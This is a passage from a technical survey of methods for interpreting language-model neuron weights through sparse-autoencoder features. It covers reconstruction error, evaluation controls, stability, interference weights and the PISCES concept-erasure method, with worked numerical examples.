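Version A is ten times closer to the original weights than version B, but its mean squared error on real inputs is nine times larger. With ReLU, version A stops firing on half of the inputs. Cosine similarity doesn't distinguish the two versions. Avrahamy and colleagues report reconstructions with a cosine above 0.95 and at least 0.7 times the original length. A reconstruction exactly at both limits would have an error 40% as long as the original vector, and the effect on the neuron's behaviour would depend on the error's direction.

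In a gated neuron, an error e in the read vector changes the activation on input x by σ(w_gate · x)(e · x). The error therefore matters only on inputs where the gate is open, and its mean squared effect should be measured with the matrix E[σ(w_gate · x)² xxᵀ].

An average over inputs can still hide a rare concept. If Korean appears in one of every 10,000 inputs, and leaving it out of the explanation shifts the dot product by 10 each time, the omission adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error.

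A dictionary can also reconstruct weights well without having found the right parts. Any 2,304 linearly independent directions can rebuild every read vector in Gemma-2-2B exactly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested activation SAEs on artificial data. Each vector had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 out of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts are in real text, four SAE designs all explained 71% of the variance, but one recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common ones.

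### Prediction

An explanation should let someone predict the neuron's activation on new text, including its size and sign. Researchers usually have a language model make the prediction. In simulation, the model reads the explanation and predicts the activation on each token. In detection, it picks out the passages that activate the neuron. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are on the activating tokens. EleutherAI, a research group that uses detection and fuzzing, draws its activating examples from every tenth of the activation range, so they include weak activations as well as strong ones.

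The choice of non-activating examples matters just as much. For example, "military text" is too broad an explanation for the neuron that fires on military text ending in "base" or "bases". Suppose 1% of all text is military and the neuron fires on a fifth of that. If half of the test passages activate the neuron and the rest are random passages that don't, the explanation will be right more than 99% of the time, even though it is wrong on four fifths of military text. The test would expose this mistake if its non-activating examples included more military passages without "base" or "bases".

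Explanations based only on a neuron's strongest activations tend to fail on inputs that activate it less strongly. In the comparisons by Avrahamy and colleagues, descriptions derived from weights did about as well as those from one activation-based method on a neuron's top 100 inputs, but clearly better on inputs ranked 100 to 500. Even those inputs are far from typical, since rank 500 in a sample of 2 million tokens is still in the top 0.03%.

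Another of the paper's tests checks whether a proposed part of a gate vector matches the neuron's behaviour. A language model writes 40 examples that fit the part's description and 40 that don't. The part passes if the neuron's average peak activation is significantly higher on the first set. With samples of this size, a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations is enough to pass. Passing therefore shows that the described concept raises the activation, but the concept could account for only a small share of it.

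The scores also depend on how the researcher sets up the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the evaluation procedure on two models and concluded that such scores do not reflect stable properties of the features. A score of 0.8 in one paper and 0.7 in another may therefore be weak evidence that the first explanation is better.

### Reading, gating and writing

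A gated neuron's behavior can't be predicted from its gate vector alone or its write vector alone. For example, the made-up neuron has a gate dot product of 3 on two inputs but adds opposite vectors on them, so "promotes tea" is true on only one.

Separate explanations of all three vectors can still leave out how they combine. When the gate is well open, Swish returns roughly its input, so the activation is approximately (w_gate · x)(w_in · x). If the gate vector is a sum of parts g_i and the read vector a sum of parts r_j, this is

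a(x) ≈ Σ_i Σ_j (g_i · x)(r_j · x)

Suppose the read and write vectors each have one part for citations and one for Korean, and the Korean part of the read vector is negative. The neuron then adds its write vector on citations and subtracts it on Korean text. Listing "citations, Korean" for both vectors would not show this difference.

Avrahamy and colleagues write two descriptions of each neuron, one for positive activations and one for negative. Each pairs the gate's parts with the read-vector parts of one polarity. Their test of completeness covers only the gate. A judge sees a text that activates the neuron and must choose the matching part from five descriptions, four of which belong to other neurons. The write vector has no equivalent test because the neuron writes all of the vector's parts at once whenever it fires.

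### Causation

If a part of a weight vector is responsible for some of the neuron's behaviour, removing it should remove that behaviour and leave the rest alone. For a part with direction v of length 1, the usual removal is a projection:

w_ablated = w − (w · v) v

The new dot product, as a fraction of the old one, is

1 − (w · v)(v · x) / (w · x)

It should be close to 0 on inputs that belong to the part and close to 1 on the others.

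An explanation can rebuild the weights perfectly and still fail to separate the neuron's responses to different concepts. Suppose a read vector is exactly 3 times a "riding" direction (1, 0) plus 4 times a "parents" direction (0.6, 0.8), which makes it (5.4, 3.2). Its dot product with an input about riding, (2, 0), is 10.8. Projecting the parents direction out of the read vector leaves (1.92, −1.44), and the dot product falls to 3.84. Because the two directions overlap, removing "parents" also removes 64% of the response to riding. Some overlap is unavoidable if the model stores concepts in superposition, so the test has to allow for it.

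The way researchers sort the inputs can also make the result look stronger than it is. Avrahamy and colleagues assign each input to the part with the largest v · x, which also appears in the formula for the effect of removing the part. Some of the contrast between the inputs assigned to a part and other inputs therefore comes from the sorting, and repeating the procedure with meaningless directions at the same angles to w would show how much.

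### What the neuron computes and what the network uses it for

These tests concern the neuron's activation and the vector it adds, so an explanation could pass all of them without showing what function the neuron has in the model. For example, an explanation could correctly describe the computation of a neuron that detects Korean, even if the neuron has no function because no later layer uses its vector or a later neuron cancels it.

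How the network uses the neuron depends on other weights. If a later neuron has a read or gate vector r, the first neuron directly adds a(x)(r · w_out) to the later neuron's dot product, ignoring layer normalisation. For a neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the later layers contain 64,512 MLP neurons with two such vectors each. This gives 129,024 dot products, not counting attention or any route through a third component. Vocabulary projection covers only the direct route to the output.

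This also changes how to measure reconstruction on the write side. An error e in the write vector changes the dot product with each later read vector r by a(x)(r · e), so the error should be weighted by the sum of rrᵀ over those vectors instead of the average of xxᵀ over inputs. An error orthogonal to every r changes none of these dot products, however large it is.

Avrahamy and colleagues test a write vector by inserting it into a prompt that leads the model to repeat words, then checking whether removing one part of the vector also removes the matching words from the output. This shows what the model can decode from the vector when prompted to, but later layers may use the vector differently on ordinary text. A researcher would have to change the neuron in the running model and trace the effect to find out how they use it.

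### Controls

A method that produces equally good explanations for an untrained network is not measuring what the trained one has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on activation SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they compared five versions:

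- the trained model
- a model whose weights are all random, but with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that no word has a consistent vector

The researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream, using 100 million tokens of text and allowing 32 active features per token. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then wrote explanations for 100 features from each SAE, and they scored these explanations by fuzzing. The score is the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

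The three untrained versions scored about as well as the trained model, and only the noise version scored at chance. For the largest model, Papernotes, a website that summarises machine-learning papers, gives scores of 0.79 for the trained version, 0.87 to 0.88 for the untrained ones and 0.50 for noise. If these figures are right, the untrained networks scored higher than the trained one. Reconstruction scores were also similar.

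One possible reason is that text is already sparse, and random weights preserve this sparsity. If x = Σ_m z_m d_m, then multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = Σ_m z_m (W d_m), which has the same few non-zero strengths z_m. An SAE trained on Wx can recover these strengths, but they describe the text rather than W. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks add sparsity of their own, and they leave open which effect matters more.

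Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepted the result but attributed it to the scoring. One argued that SAEs on random networks still learn features for single tokens, and that these are the easiest to explain because "fires on this token" predicts their activations almost perfectly. Bricken and colleagues had already found such features, for tokens such as "span" and "nature", when they trained an SAE on a randomised version of their one-layer model in 2023. They couldn't make sense of the features that responded to more than one token.

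Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. They measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Some features of the trained model were both widely spread and well explained. The control therefore undermines average scores as evidence, but it doesn't discredit every individual feature, and Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from training.

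Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. On a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, they compared normal SAEs with versions whose decoder directions were either random and fixed or allowed to move only a limited distance from a random start. The limited version almost matched normal training, explaining 0.79 of the variance against 0.85 in one design and scoring 0.88 against 0.90 for interpretability in another. But its directions only had to keep a cosine of 0.8 with their starting directions, which leaves room for a component of 0.6 in a learned direction. Two unrelated vectors in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a direction with a learned component that large is hardly random. The version with fixed directions is a fairer control, and it did clearly worse, explaining 0.58 of the variance and scoring 0.57–0.62 against 0.72–0.74 on a test of editing single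 facts.

The equivalent control for weights is to explain a random vector. If 16,384 features also point in random directions, their cosines with a random read vector in Gemma-2-2B will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or about 0.02, and the largest will be about 0.08. A method that lists the best-matching features will still list some for this vector, with labels as readable as any others. A real neuron's matches are therefore evidence only if their cosines are well above 0.08.

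A control can also be too weak. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve physical equations, uses untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as its baseline. It rejects the simpler method of shuffling a concept's values across positions, because shuffling destroys smoothness and every smooth concept then passes. Shuffling the entries of a weight vector is similarly weak because it destroys any alignment with the residual stream, including alignment unrelated to the proposed concept.

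With thousands of features to choose from, some will also match by luck. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls for this by giving each feature a decoy with similar correlations but no extra information about the label. It selects only features that beat their decoys by enough to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%. Of 512 highly active features in Pythia-70M, 129 were selected as relevant to whether a film review was positive. Enkhbayar calls the other 75% noise or spurious correlation, which goes too far, because a feature for Korean would fail this test and still be real. The 10% limit also relies on approximating the features' activations with a normal distribution, which fits poorly because most activations are zero.

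### Stability

If an explanation identifies the real parts of a neuron, repeating the procedure from a different random start should find the same parts. Only 30% of features reappeared in the large dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose compared. If an explanation uses five features from such a dictionary, and each has an independent 30% chance of reappearing, a second dictionary will contain an average of 1.5 of them, and all five about once in 400 attempts.

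Smaller dictionaries are much more stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained an SAE with only 15 features five times, and on average 93.3% of the features matched between runs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) varied the size directly:

| Features in the dictionary | Matched in a second run | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
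| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

A larger dictionary has more features that reappear in a second run, though they make up a smaller share of the total. A researcher with a large dictionary could therefore explain neurons using only those features, but this would leave more of each weight vector unexplained.

An unstable method can give different explanations that predict equally well, because the same vector can be a sum of different parts. Instability counts against the claim that any particular set of parts is the real one. Stability doesn't show that an explanation is correct, because a method can make the same mistake every time. A dictionary that copies the neurons is perfectly stable, and so is a word list from an early layer where vocabulary projection doesn't work.

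### Brevity

A neuron's weights already predict its activation exactly, so an explanation has to be shorter or at least easier to use. In Gemma-2-2B, each neuron has three weight vectors containing 6,912 numbers in total. If 32 features were enough for each vector, the explanation would need 96 features, with a number to identify each feature and another for its strength. That would be 192 numbers, which is 36 times shorter than the weights.

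This leaves out the dictionary, whose 16,384 decoder directions contain 37.7 million numbers. The weights of all the neurons in one layer contain 63.7 million. The explanations of those neurons add 1.8 million numbers to the dictionary, so the total is still about 38% shorter than the weights. But anyone who wants to know when the features are active also needs the encoder, which brings the total to 77 million numbers, more than the layer itself. If one dictionary worked for many layers, it would only have to be counted once for all of them.

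Researchers disagree about whether this is the right way to count. Critics of SAEs point out that an SAE adds parameters and loses accuracy, so it makes the description of a network longer and worse. Defenders answer that the description should cover both the network and its behaviour on a body of data. Only a few features are active on each input, so a record of that behaviour can be shorter when written in terms of features.

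The critics reply that a dictionary with one feature for every input would have the fewest active features but explain nothing. The defenders agree, but say that such a description grows with every new input, whereas a good one reuses the same features in new combinations. The critics also note that training a smaller model shortens the description too, if some loss of accuracy is acceptable. The defenders answer that this doesn't help, because a smaller model that performs equally well has probably packed more computation into superposition, and what it does on the data is no simpler.

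Neither side has a precise definition of description length that settles the matter. The answer depends on which parts a description may use, when a part counts as active, and how the record is compressed. If any computer program is allowed, the shortest one that reproduces the network might be impossible to read.

The defenders' answer is weaker for a single neuron's weights. The weights are a fixed list of numbers, and an explanation of them is supposed to hold for every input, so there is no growing record to compress. The number of features needed per vector therefore matters. The dictionaries that compressed Llama's matrices used about 1,090 entries to rebuild a read vector of 2,048 numbers. Each entry needs an index and a strength, so the description takes about 2,180 numbers, slightly more than the read vector itself.

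## Writing a neuron's weights in terms of SAE features

Public collections of SAEs trained on activations, such as Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 and Llama Scope for Llama 3.1, already have labels for many of their features, whereas a dictionary learned from the weights themselves would come without labels. Two short derivations show how to apply one of these SAEs to a neuron's weights, using the decoder directions to describe what the neuron reads and the encoder directions to describe what it writes.

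### What a neuron reads

Take an SAE trained on the residual stream just before the neuron's layer. It splits an activation vector x into

x = Σ_m z_m d_m + b + ε

where z_m and d_m are now the strengths and decoder directions of the SAE's features, b is the decoder's bias and ε is whatever the SAE fails to rebuild. Compared with the earlier sum over concepts, the dot product with the neuron's read vector w gains two terms:

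w · x = Σ_m z_m (w · d_m) + w · b + w · ε

This holds for any SAE, because a worse SAE has a larger ε. The feature's effect on the neuron is w · d_m. If it is 0.5, each unit of the feature adds 0.5 to the neuron's dot product. The effect depends only on fixed parameters, so only the strength z_m changes with the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) also separates connections between features into a fixed part and an input-dependent part. The same formula gives the gate vector its own set of effects.

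Llama and Gemma normalise x before it reaches the neuron. They divide it by its typical size, then multiply each coordinate by a learned constant. Multiplying the constants into w in advance accounts for the second step. For a given input, the division scales all the effects by the same positive number, so their signs and relative sizes stay the same.

### What a neuron writes

For the write side, take an SAE trained on the output of the whole MLP layer, y = Σ_i a_i w_out,i, where a_i is the activation of neuron i. Before its nonlinearity, the encoder computes the following for feature j, whose encoder direction is e_j:

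p_j = e_j · y + β_j = Σ_i a_i (e_j · w_out,i) + β_j

Here β_j collects the bias terms. Each neuron i therefore contributes exactly its activation times e_j · w_out,i to the sum for feature j. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) relies on this sum when it applies SAEs trained on MLP outputs to single write vectors, using the encoder matrix without the nonlinearity.

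After the nonlinearity, the neurons' contributions are no longer additive. Suppose β_j is −2, one neuron adds 3 to the feature, and another adds 1. The total is 2, so with ReLU the feature has strength 2. Removing only the second neuron lowers the strength to 1, a loss of 1, and removing only the first lowers it to 0, a loss of 2. These losses sum to 3, which is more than the feature's original strength. With a TopK rule, a neuron that adds nothing to a feature can still switch it off by raising other features above it.

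### Effects and expansion coefficients

A feature's effect on a neuron is easy to confuse with its coefficient when the weight vector is written as a sum of dictionary directions. Suppose a dictionary has the directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and a neuron has the read vector w = (2, −1). The effects are

w · d₁ = 2 and w · d₂ = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4

To expand w, we solve w = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ for c₁ and c₂. The second coordinate gives 0.8c₂ = −1, so c₂ = −1.25. The first gives c₁ + 0.6c₂ = 2, so c₁ = 2.75.

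If the features have strengths 1 and 2, then x = d₁ + 2d₂ = (2.2, 1.6). The effects and the coefficients both give the same input to the neuron, but the effects multiply the feature strengths, while the coefficients multiply the dot products of x with the directions.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect, w · d | 2 | 0.4 | |
| Strength in x | 1 | 2 | |
| Effect × strength | 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
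| Coefficient in w | 2.75 | −1.25 | |
| Dot product, d · x | 2.2 | 2.6 | |
| Coefficient × dot product | 6.05 | −3.25 | 2.8 |

The second feature raises the neuron's input, yet its coefficient is negative because the two directions overlap (d₁ · d₂ = 0.6). The d₁ term of w already contributes 2.75 × 0.6 = 1.65 to the neuron's response to feature 2. The total response is 0.4, so feature 2's coefficient must be 0.4 − 1.65 = −1.25. In general, a feature's effect is its own coefficient plus the sum of every other feature's coefficient times the overlap between the two features' directions. The effects equal the coefficients only if the directions are perpendicular, which superposition rules out.

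The difference matters when editing weights. Deleting feature 2 from the expansion by setting its coefficient to zero leaves (2.75, 0), which raises the neuron's response to that feature from 0.4 to 1.65. Projecting d₂ out of w avoids this but, as in the riding example, also weakens the response to the other feature.

Dot products with the encoder directions are closer to the coefficients. In this example, the encoder directions (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) recover the strengths of both features exactly from any x, so their dot products with w are its coefficients, 2.75 and −1.25. When there are more features than dimensions, no encoder can recover the strengths exactly for every vector, but a trained encoder still has to correct for overlaps between features. Liu and Deng measured the cosine between each feature's encoder and decoder directions. It averaged about 0.8 in most layers of Gemma-2-9B,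 about 0.55 in early layers, and well below the Gemma values in Llama-3.1-8B.

A ranking of features can therefore depend on whether the researcher uses encoder or decoder directions. For example, Avrahamy and colleagues ranked SAE features by their encoder directions when they built a baseline for gate vectors. The decoder directions would have given the features' effects on the gate.

### Running the whole autoencoder on a weight vector

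The simplest approach would be to feed a neuron's weight vector into the SAE as if it were an activation and see which features are active. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) tested this on steering vectors, which are also not activations. Researchers add these vectors to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi computed theirs by averaging the differences between activations on paired prompts, and used it to make Gemma-2-2B more or less willing to accept correction.

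The steering vector was much shorter than a normal activation, so the encoder's biases largely determined its output. When Mayne and colleagues fed the SAE a vector of zeros instead, four of the five most active features were the same. Feature 4888 had a strength of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zeros.

Making the vector longer didn't solve the problem. All activations share a component, whatever the text, and the biases compensate for it. On random prompts, the activations point strongly away from feature 4888, and a bias of 86.2 brings the total back to about zero. Subtracting one activation from another removes the shared component but not the bias. There is also no reason to expect a weight vector to contain that component.

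The length of a weight vector is also arbitrary, because doubling a gated neuron's read vector and halving its write vector leaves the neuron's output unchanged on every input. Suppose a feature's encoder direction has a dot product of 3 with the read vector, and the feature's bias is −5. The feature is inactive, since 3 − 5 is negative. After the doubling, the sum is 6 − 5 = 1, so the feature is active, even though the neuron computes the same function.

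Negative feature strengths are a separate problem because most SAEs allow only positive ones (*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). Mayne and colleagues found that 51.2% of the features active on their prompts were more active on the prompts that the steering vector points away from. The SAE gives such features a strength of zero, and it can also give misleading positive strengths to other features. For example, their vector pointed away from feature 14004, which has a cosine of −0.82 with feature 3517, so the SAE gave feature 3517 a positive strength even though that feature rarely fires on either set of prompts.

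Neurons' weights have no preferred sign, so the same errors should occur when the encoder is applied to them. Dropping the biases and the nonlinearity avoids these errors, but the encoder's output is still not a good expansion. If the example's two features had the same encoder and decoder directions, the encoder would return their effects, 2 and 0.4. The decoder would then produce 2d₁ + 0.4d₂ = (2.24, 0.32) instead of (2, −1), an error 60% as long as the original vector.

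Another option is to keep the dictionary, discard the encoder and search for coefficients directly. Mayne and colleagues say that this overcomes the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it still needs a way to handle negative coefficients. There may also be more than one good set of coefficients.

### Several expansions of the same vector

If we add a third direction, d₃ = (0.8, −0.6), to the example, the read vector can also be written as 0.67d₁ + 1.67d₃, where feature 2's coefficient is zero. A feature's coefficient therefore depends on what else is in the dictionary. The effects of features 1 and 2 are still 2 and 0.4, because an effect depends only on the neuron and that feature's direction.

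Sparsity can make an expansion unique. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* gives the standard condition: if any 2s dictionary entries are linearly independent, a vector has at most one expansion with s entries or fewer. In Gemma-2-2B, this can hold only up to s = 1,152 because the vectors have 2,304 dimensions. The compression dictionaries for Llama used about 1,090 entries per vector. Uniqueness would have required any set of about 2,180 entries to be linearly independent, which is impossible in 2,048 dimensions.

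Even when the sparsest expansion is unique, it may be impractical to find, because the search is intractable in general. The condition for uniqueness also applies only to exact expansions. If a researcher accepts a reconstruction that is 95% right, many different sets of features may qualify.

Another source of disagreement is that two SAEs trained on the same activations learn partly different features. Paulo and Belrose found that the features varied less between ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity.

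Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give some reason to worry less about features that change from run to run. Across the models, layers and dictionary sizes they compared, the stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms of text, but together they lay in lower-dimensional subspaces that reappeared across runs.

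This could mean that the individual effects on a neuron are arbitrary but their combined size is not. Suppose one SAE covers a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another covers it with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). For a neuron with weights w = (2, −1), the effects are 2 and −1 with the first SAE, and 0.71 and −2.12 with the second. The squares sum to 5 in both cases because both pairs of directions describe the same part of w. It would be safer to report that the neuron reads from this plane than to name either pair of features.

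### What the SAE fails to rebuild

The term w · ε in the reading formula can be large even when the SAE reconstructs most of x. Suppose the example has a third coordinate that no feature covers, so that w = (2, −1, 3) and x = (2.2, 1.6, 0.8). The SAE misses only the 0.8, which is 8% of the squared length of x. The neuron's input is 2.8 + 2.4 = 5.2, and the 2.4, or 46% of the input, comes from the part the SAE missed.

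Features missing from the dictionary, such as the Korean one in the earlier example, add to the same term. A researcher can measure this term for each neuron by running text through the model and comparing w · x with the sum over features. An SAE's average reconstruction score can't replace this check, because a neuron may depend on the directions that the SAE reconstructs worst.

These errors are large enough to matter in practice. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries to reconstruct the outputs of MLP layers. Their largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. They attribute part of this error to the dictionaries being too small to include every concept the model represents. On a prompt that disguised a request for malware by scrambling the spelling, almost everything they could trace on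 the scrambled words led back to reconstruction errors.

### Interference weights

Superposition produces effects that serve no purpose. Suppose a neuron in Gemma-2-2B has a read vector exactly equal to one of 16,384 feature directions, and the other directions are random. The matching feature's effect on the neuron is 1, while the other 16,383 features have accidental effects that average about zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. On an input where 50 of those other features are active at strength 1, their effects add up to roughly ±0.15, which is tolerable. But the squares of all the accidental effects sum to about 7, compared with 1 for the matching feature. Trained features are not random, and related ones overlap more, so some accidental effects will be much larger than 0.02.

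Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights. They ask readers to treat the note like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. They returned to the toy network, this time compressing 100 concepts into 20 numbers and recovering them. Multiplying the network's two matrices gives an effective weight from every concept to every output. The task needs only the 100 weights that connect each concept to its own output, so the other 9,900 are interference. When they trained a second copy from a different random start, those 100 weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

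In that network, size distinguishes the real weights from the interference weights. Olah and colleagues then built a harder version, with 128 concepts in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task, in which the two overlap in size, so no cut-off can separate them. They had already seen the same overlap in a real model, in the output weights of a feature for base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits.

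Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. To complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to an output token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The weight connects two tokens, which need no learned dictionary, so a badly trained SAE can't be the cause of this interference.

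They measured two properties of each weight. Its effectiveness is how much the model's predictions change without it, and its helpfulness is how much the loss rises without it. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size:

- For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights pointed to fragments of Chinese characters and were helpful.
- For a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights pointed to Arabic script and were ineffective or harmful.
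- For a feature that fires on line breaks, the largest positive inputs came from a token's position in the text. Those inputs mostly cancelled against others that arrived through attention, leaving a nearly constant total.

Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01, which was far better than removing the smallest ones. But rewriting the model as direct connections between tokens, positions and features had turned its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. In a random sample, 47.6% of these weights were helpful on average. Filtering out interference therefore didn't produce a description short enough to read.

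Neither study examined the read vectors of individual neurons, but a feature's effect on a neuron is a dot product through the same crowded residual stream. A list of the features with the largest effects on a neuron could easily include some like "utions".

There are cheaper filters than measuring the loss. Ameisen and colleagues multiply the weight V from feature i to feature j by a measure of how often the two are active together:

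V × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

where a_i and a_j are the features' activations. For a feature that promotes the names of games, this moved many unrelated features down the list. It also gave high scores to some extremely small weights, and it handles inhibition badly, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time. The filter also needs text, which gives up one of the main attractions of studying weights.

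*Circuit Insights*, by Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), avoids most of this by keeping only statistical outliers. Its WeightLens method describes a feature by the tokens and earlier features whose connections to it are several standard deviations above the rest. It then runs the tokens through the model and keeps those that activate the feature. WeightLens matched or beat existing methods on features that respond to particular tokens in any context, but it can't describe features that depend on context. Its assumption that meaningful connections are unusually large also conflicts with what Turner and colleagues found.

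Whether to discard interference weights depends on the purpose of the explanation. These weights contribute to the neuron's activation on every input where their features appear. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. An explanation meant to predict the neuron's activation on unusual inputs should therefore include them. They matter much less for explaining what training selected the neuron for.

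Olah and colleagues also question whether weights are sums of separate parts. Suppose a network stores two concepts as opposite directions along one line, and the next step has to double both. A single weight of 2 does this. Splitting it into 1 for each concept would be wrong, because either concept alone needs the full 2. If concepts share a neuron's weights in this way, an expansion could reproduce the weights exactly and still misrepresent what each part is for.

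### Explaining features from the model's weights

The same dot products can run in the other direction, from known parts of the model to unknown features. Liu and Deng explain SAE features this way, without activation data. For each feature they compute four projections:

- the encoder direction onto the token embeddings, to find the tokens that switch the feature on
- the decoder direction onto the unembedding matrix, to find the tokens it promotes
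- the decoder direction onto the next attention layer's query weights, which affect what a position looks for
- the decoder direction onto that layer's key weights, which affect whether other positions look at it

Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top tokens are spelled alike and have similar embeddings, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. In the two Gemma-2 models they studied, about a quarter of features passed all three tests on the output side. For Gemma-2-9B, the share ranged from 50% with loose cut-offs to 10% with strict ones, although its pattern across layers hardly changed. When a language model classified features from the same token lists, its labels closely matched theirs (Cohen's kappa 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). But this comparison included only features that passed all three tests or failed all three, which left out the difficult cases.

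In Gemma, which uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, semantic features are common in early and late layers and rarer in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate matrices, features that recognise input tokens are common in the earliest layers and almost vanish after the first third of the model, while features that predict output tokens rise from near zero to over 50% in the last layer.

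The second pattern is that attention scores between features are largest in the middle layers of both model families. The third is that semantic features mostly have weaker attention scores than other features, although in Llama's early layers, semantic features that detect input tokens can have stronger ones.

Liu and Deng tested these readings by ablation. They set one feature's strength to zero on the text that activates it most, which subtracts z_i d_i from the residual stream. For semantic features, they measured the change in the score of the feature's top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with between 0.02 and 0.13 for a non-semantic feature active at the same position, with a decoder direction of similar length.

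Much of this gap follows from the design. Removing a feature directly changes a token's score by about z_i times the dot product of d_i with that token's unembedding column, and Liu and Deng chose the token for which the semantic feature has the highest score. The result does show that later layers don't cancel the effect. The change in the whole next-token distribution is a fairer comparison because it isn't limited to the chosen token. Measured as KL divergence, the median change was 0.02 to 0.38 for semantic features and at most 0.005 for the others. Even here, the comparison feature may have been less active, because Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the decoder directions but not the activation strengths.

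They ran similar tests on attention. According to the weights, some features, which they call query specialists, should direct at least 95% of a head's attention to ten other features. In 93% to 100% of pairs, removing a query specialist changed that head's attention pattern more than removing a matched feature did. The weights exaggerate how specialised features are because the calculation makes all 16,384 or 32,768 features compete for attention at once, though only a few hundred might be active on real text. The weights also understate specialisation when a larger SAE splits a concept into two features that each carry half of it, since each gets half the score and may miss the cut-off.

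As Liu and Deng acknowledge, ablation can't test the input side, because zeroing a feature removes what it writes but doesn't show what activates it. Their four projections also omit the MLP layers. Including them would mean taking the dot product of each decoder direction with the read and gate vectors of the next layer's neurons. This is the same w · d_m that describes what those neurons read.

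## Removing a concept from neuron weights

If a neuron's write vector contains a Harry Potter feature, changing that part of the vector should change the model's output about Harry Potter and little else. Gur-Arieh and colleagues made such changes with PISCES (Precise In-parameter Suppression for Concept EraSure), a method designed to remove knowledge of a topic, such as guns or cannabis, from a language model while preserving the rest. Because PISCES uses SAE features to choose which weights to change and how, it is also the main causal test of explaining neuron weights with SAEs.

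### From a concept to new weights

PISCES starts by finding features for the concept. For "Culture of Greece", the researchers ranked the words in the concept's Wikipedia text by how distinctive they were and picked three by hand: *Greek*, *Greece* and *Athens*. They automatically added spelling variants and tokens with similar embeddings, such as *Athenian* and the German *Griechenland*. They then projected every feature's decoder direction onto the vocabulary and kept the features whose highest- or lowest-scoring tokens included more than four from this list.

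The researchers then checked the features by hand, keeping one with the tokens *Greek*, *Greeks* and *grecque* but rejecting one with *Italians*, *Egyptians* and *Greece*. They also dropped any feature whose removal lowered the score too much on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This left between 4 and 17 features per concept in Gemma.

The next step uses SAEs trained on MLP outputs, whose encoders can be applied to write vectors because an MLP's output is a weighted sum of them. For each chosen feature f and each neuron i, PISCES computes the response

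m_f,i = e_f · w_out,i

where e_f is the feature's encoder direction. Let M_f be the largest response of any neuron. PISCES edits the neurons with

m_f,i ≥ τ M_f

where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. In each of these neurons, it replaces the response m_f,i with −μM_f, where μ sets the strength of the edit. The decoder turns the altered list of responses back into a vector, which replaces the neuron's original write vector.

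Suppose three neurons have responses of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.15 to a feature, with τ = 0.7 and μ = 10. The cut-off is 0.21, so PISCES edits the first two neurons and sets both responses to −3. If the original write vectors had length 1, the new ones are about three times as long and point mostly away from the feature.

A neuron whose write vector points away from a concept will promote that concept when its activation is negative. The researchers therefore ran the concept's Wikipedia text through the model and recorded whether each neuron's activation was usually positive or negative. If it was usually negative, they set the response to +μM_f instead. They also reversed the sign for features that suppress the concept's tokens. After the edit, every selected neuron normally pushes the model away from the concept, including neurons that already did so. Deleting the feature from those neurons would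 have made the concept more likely.

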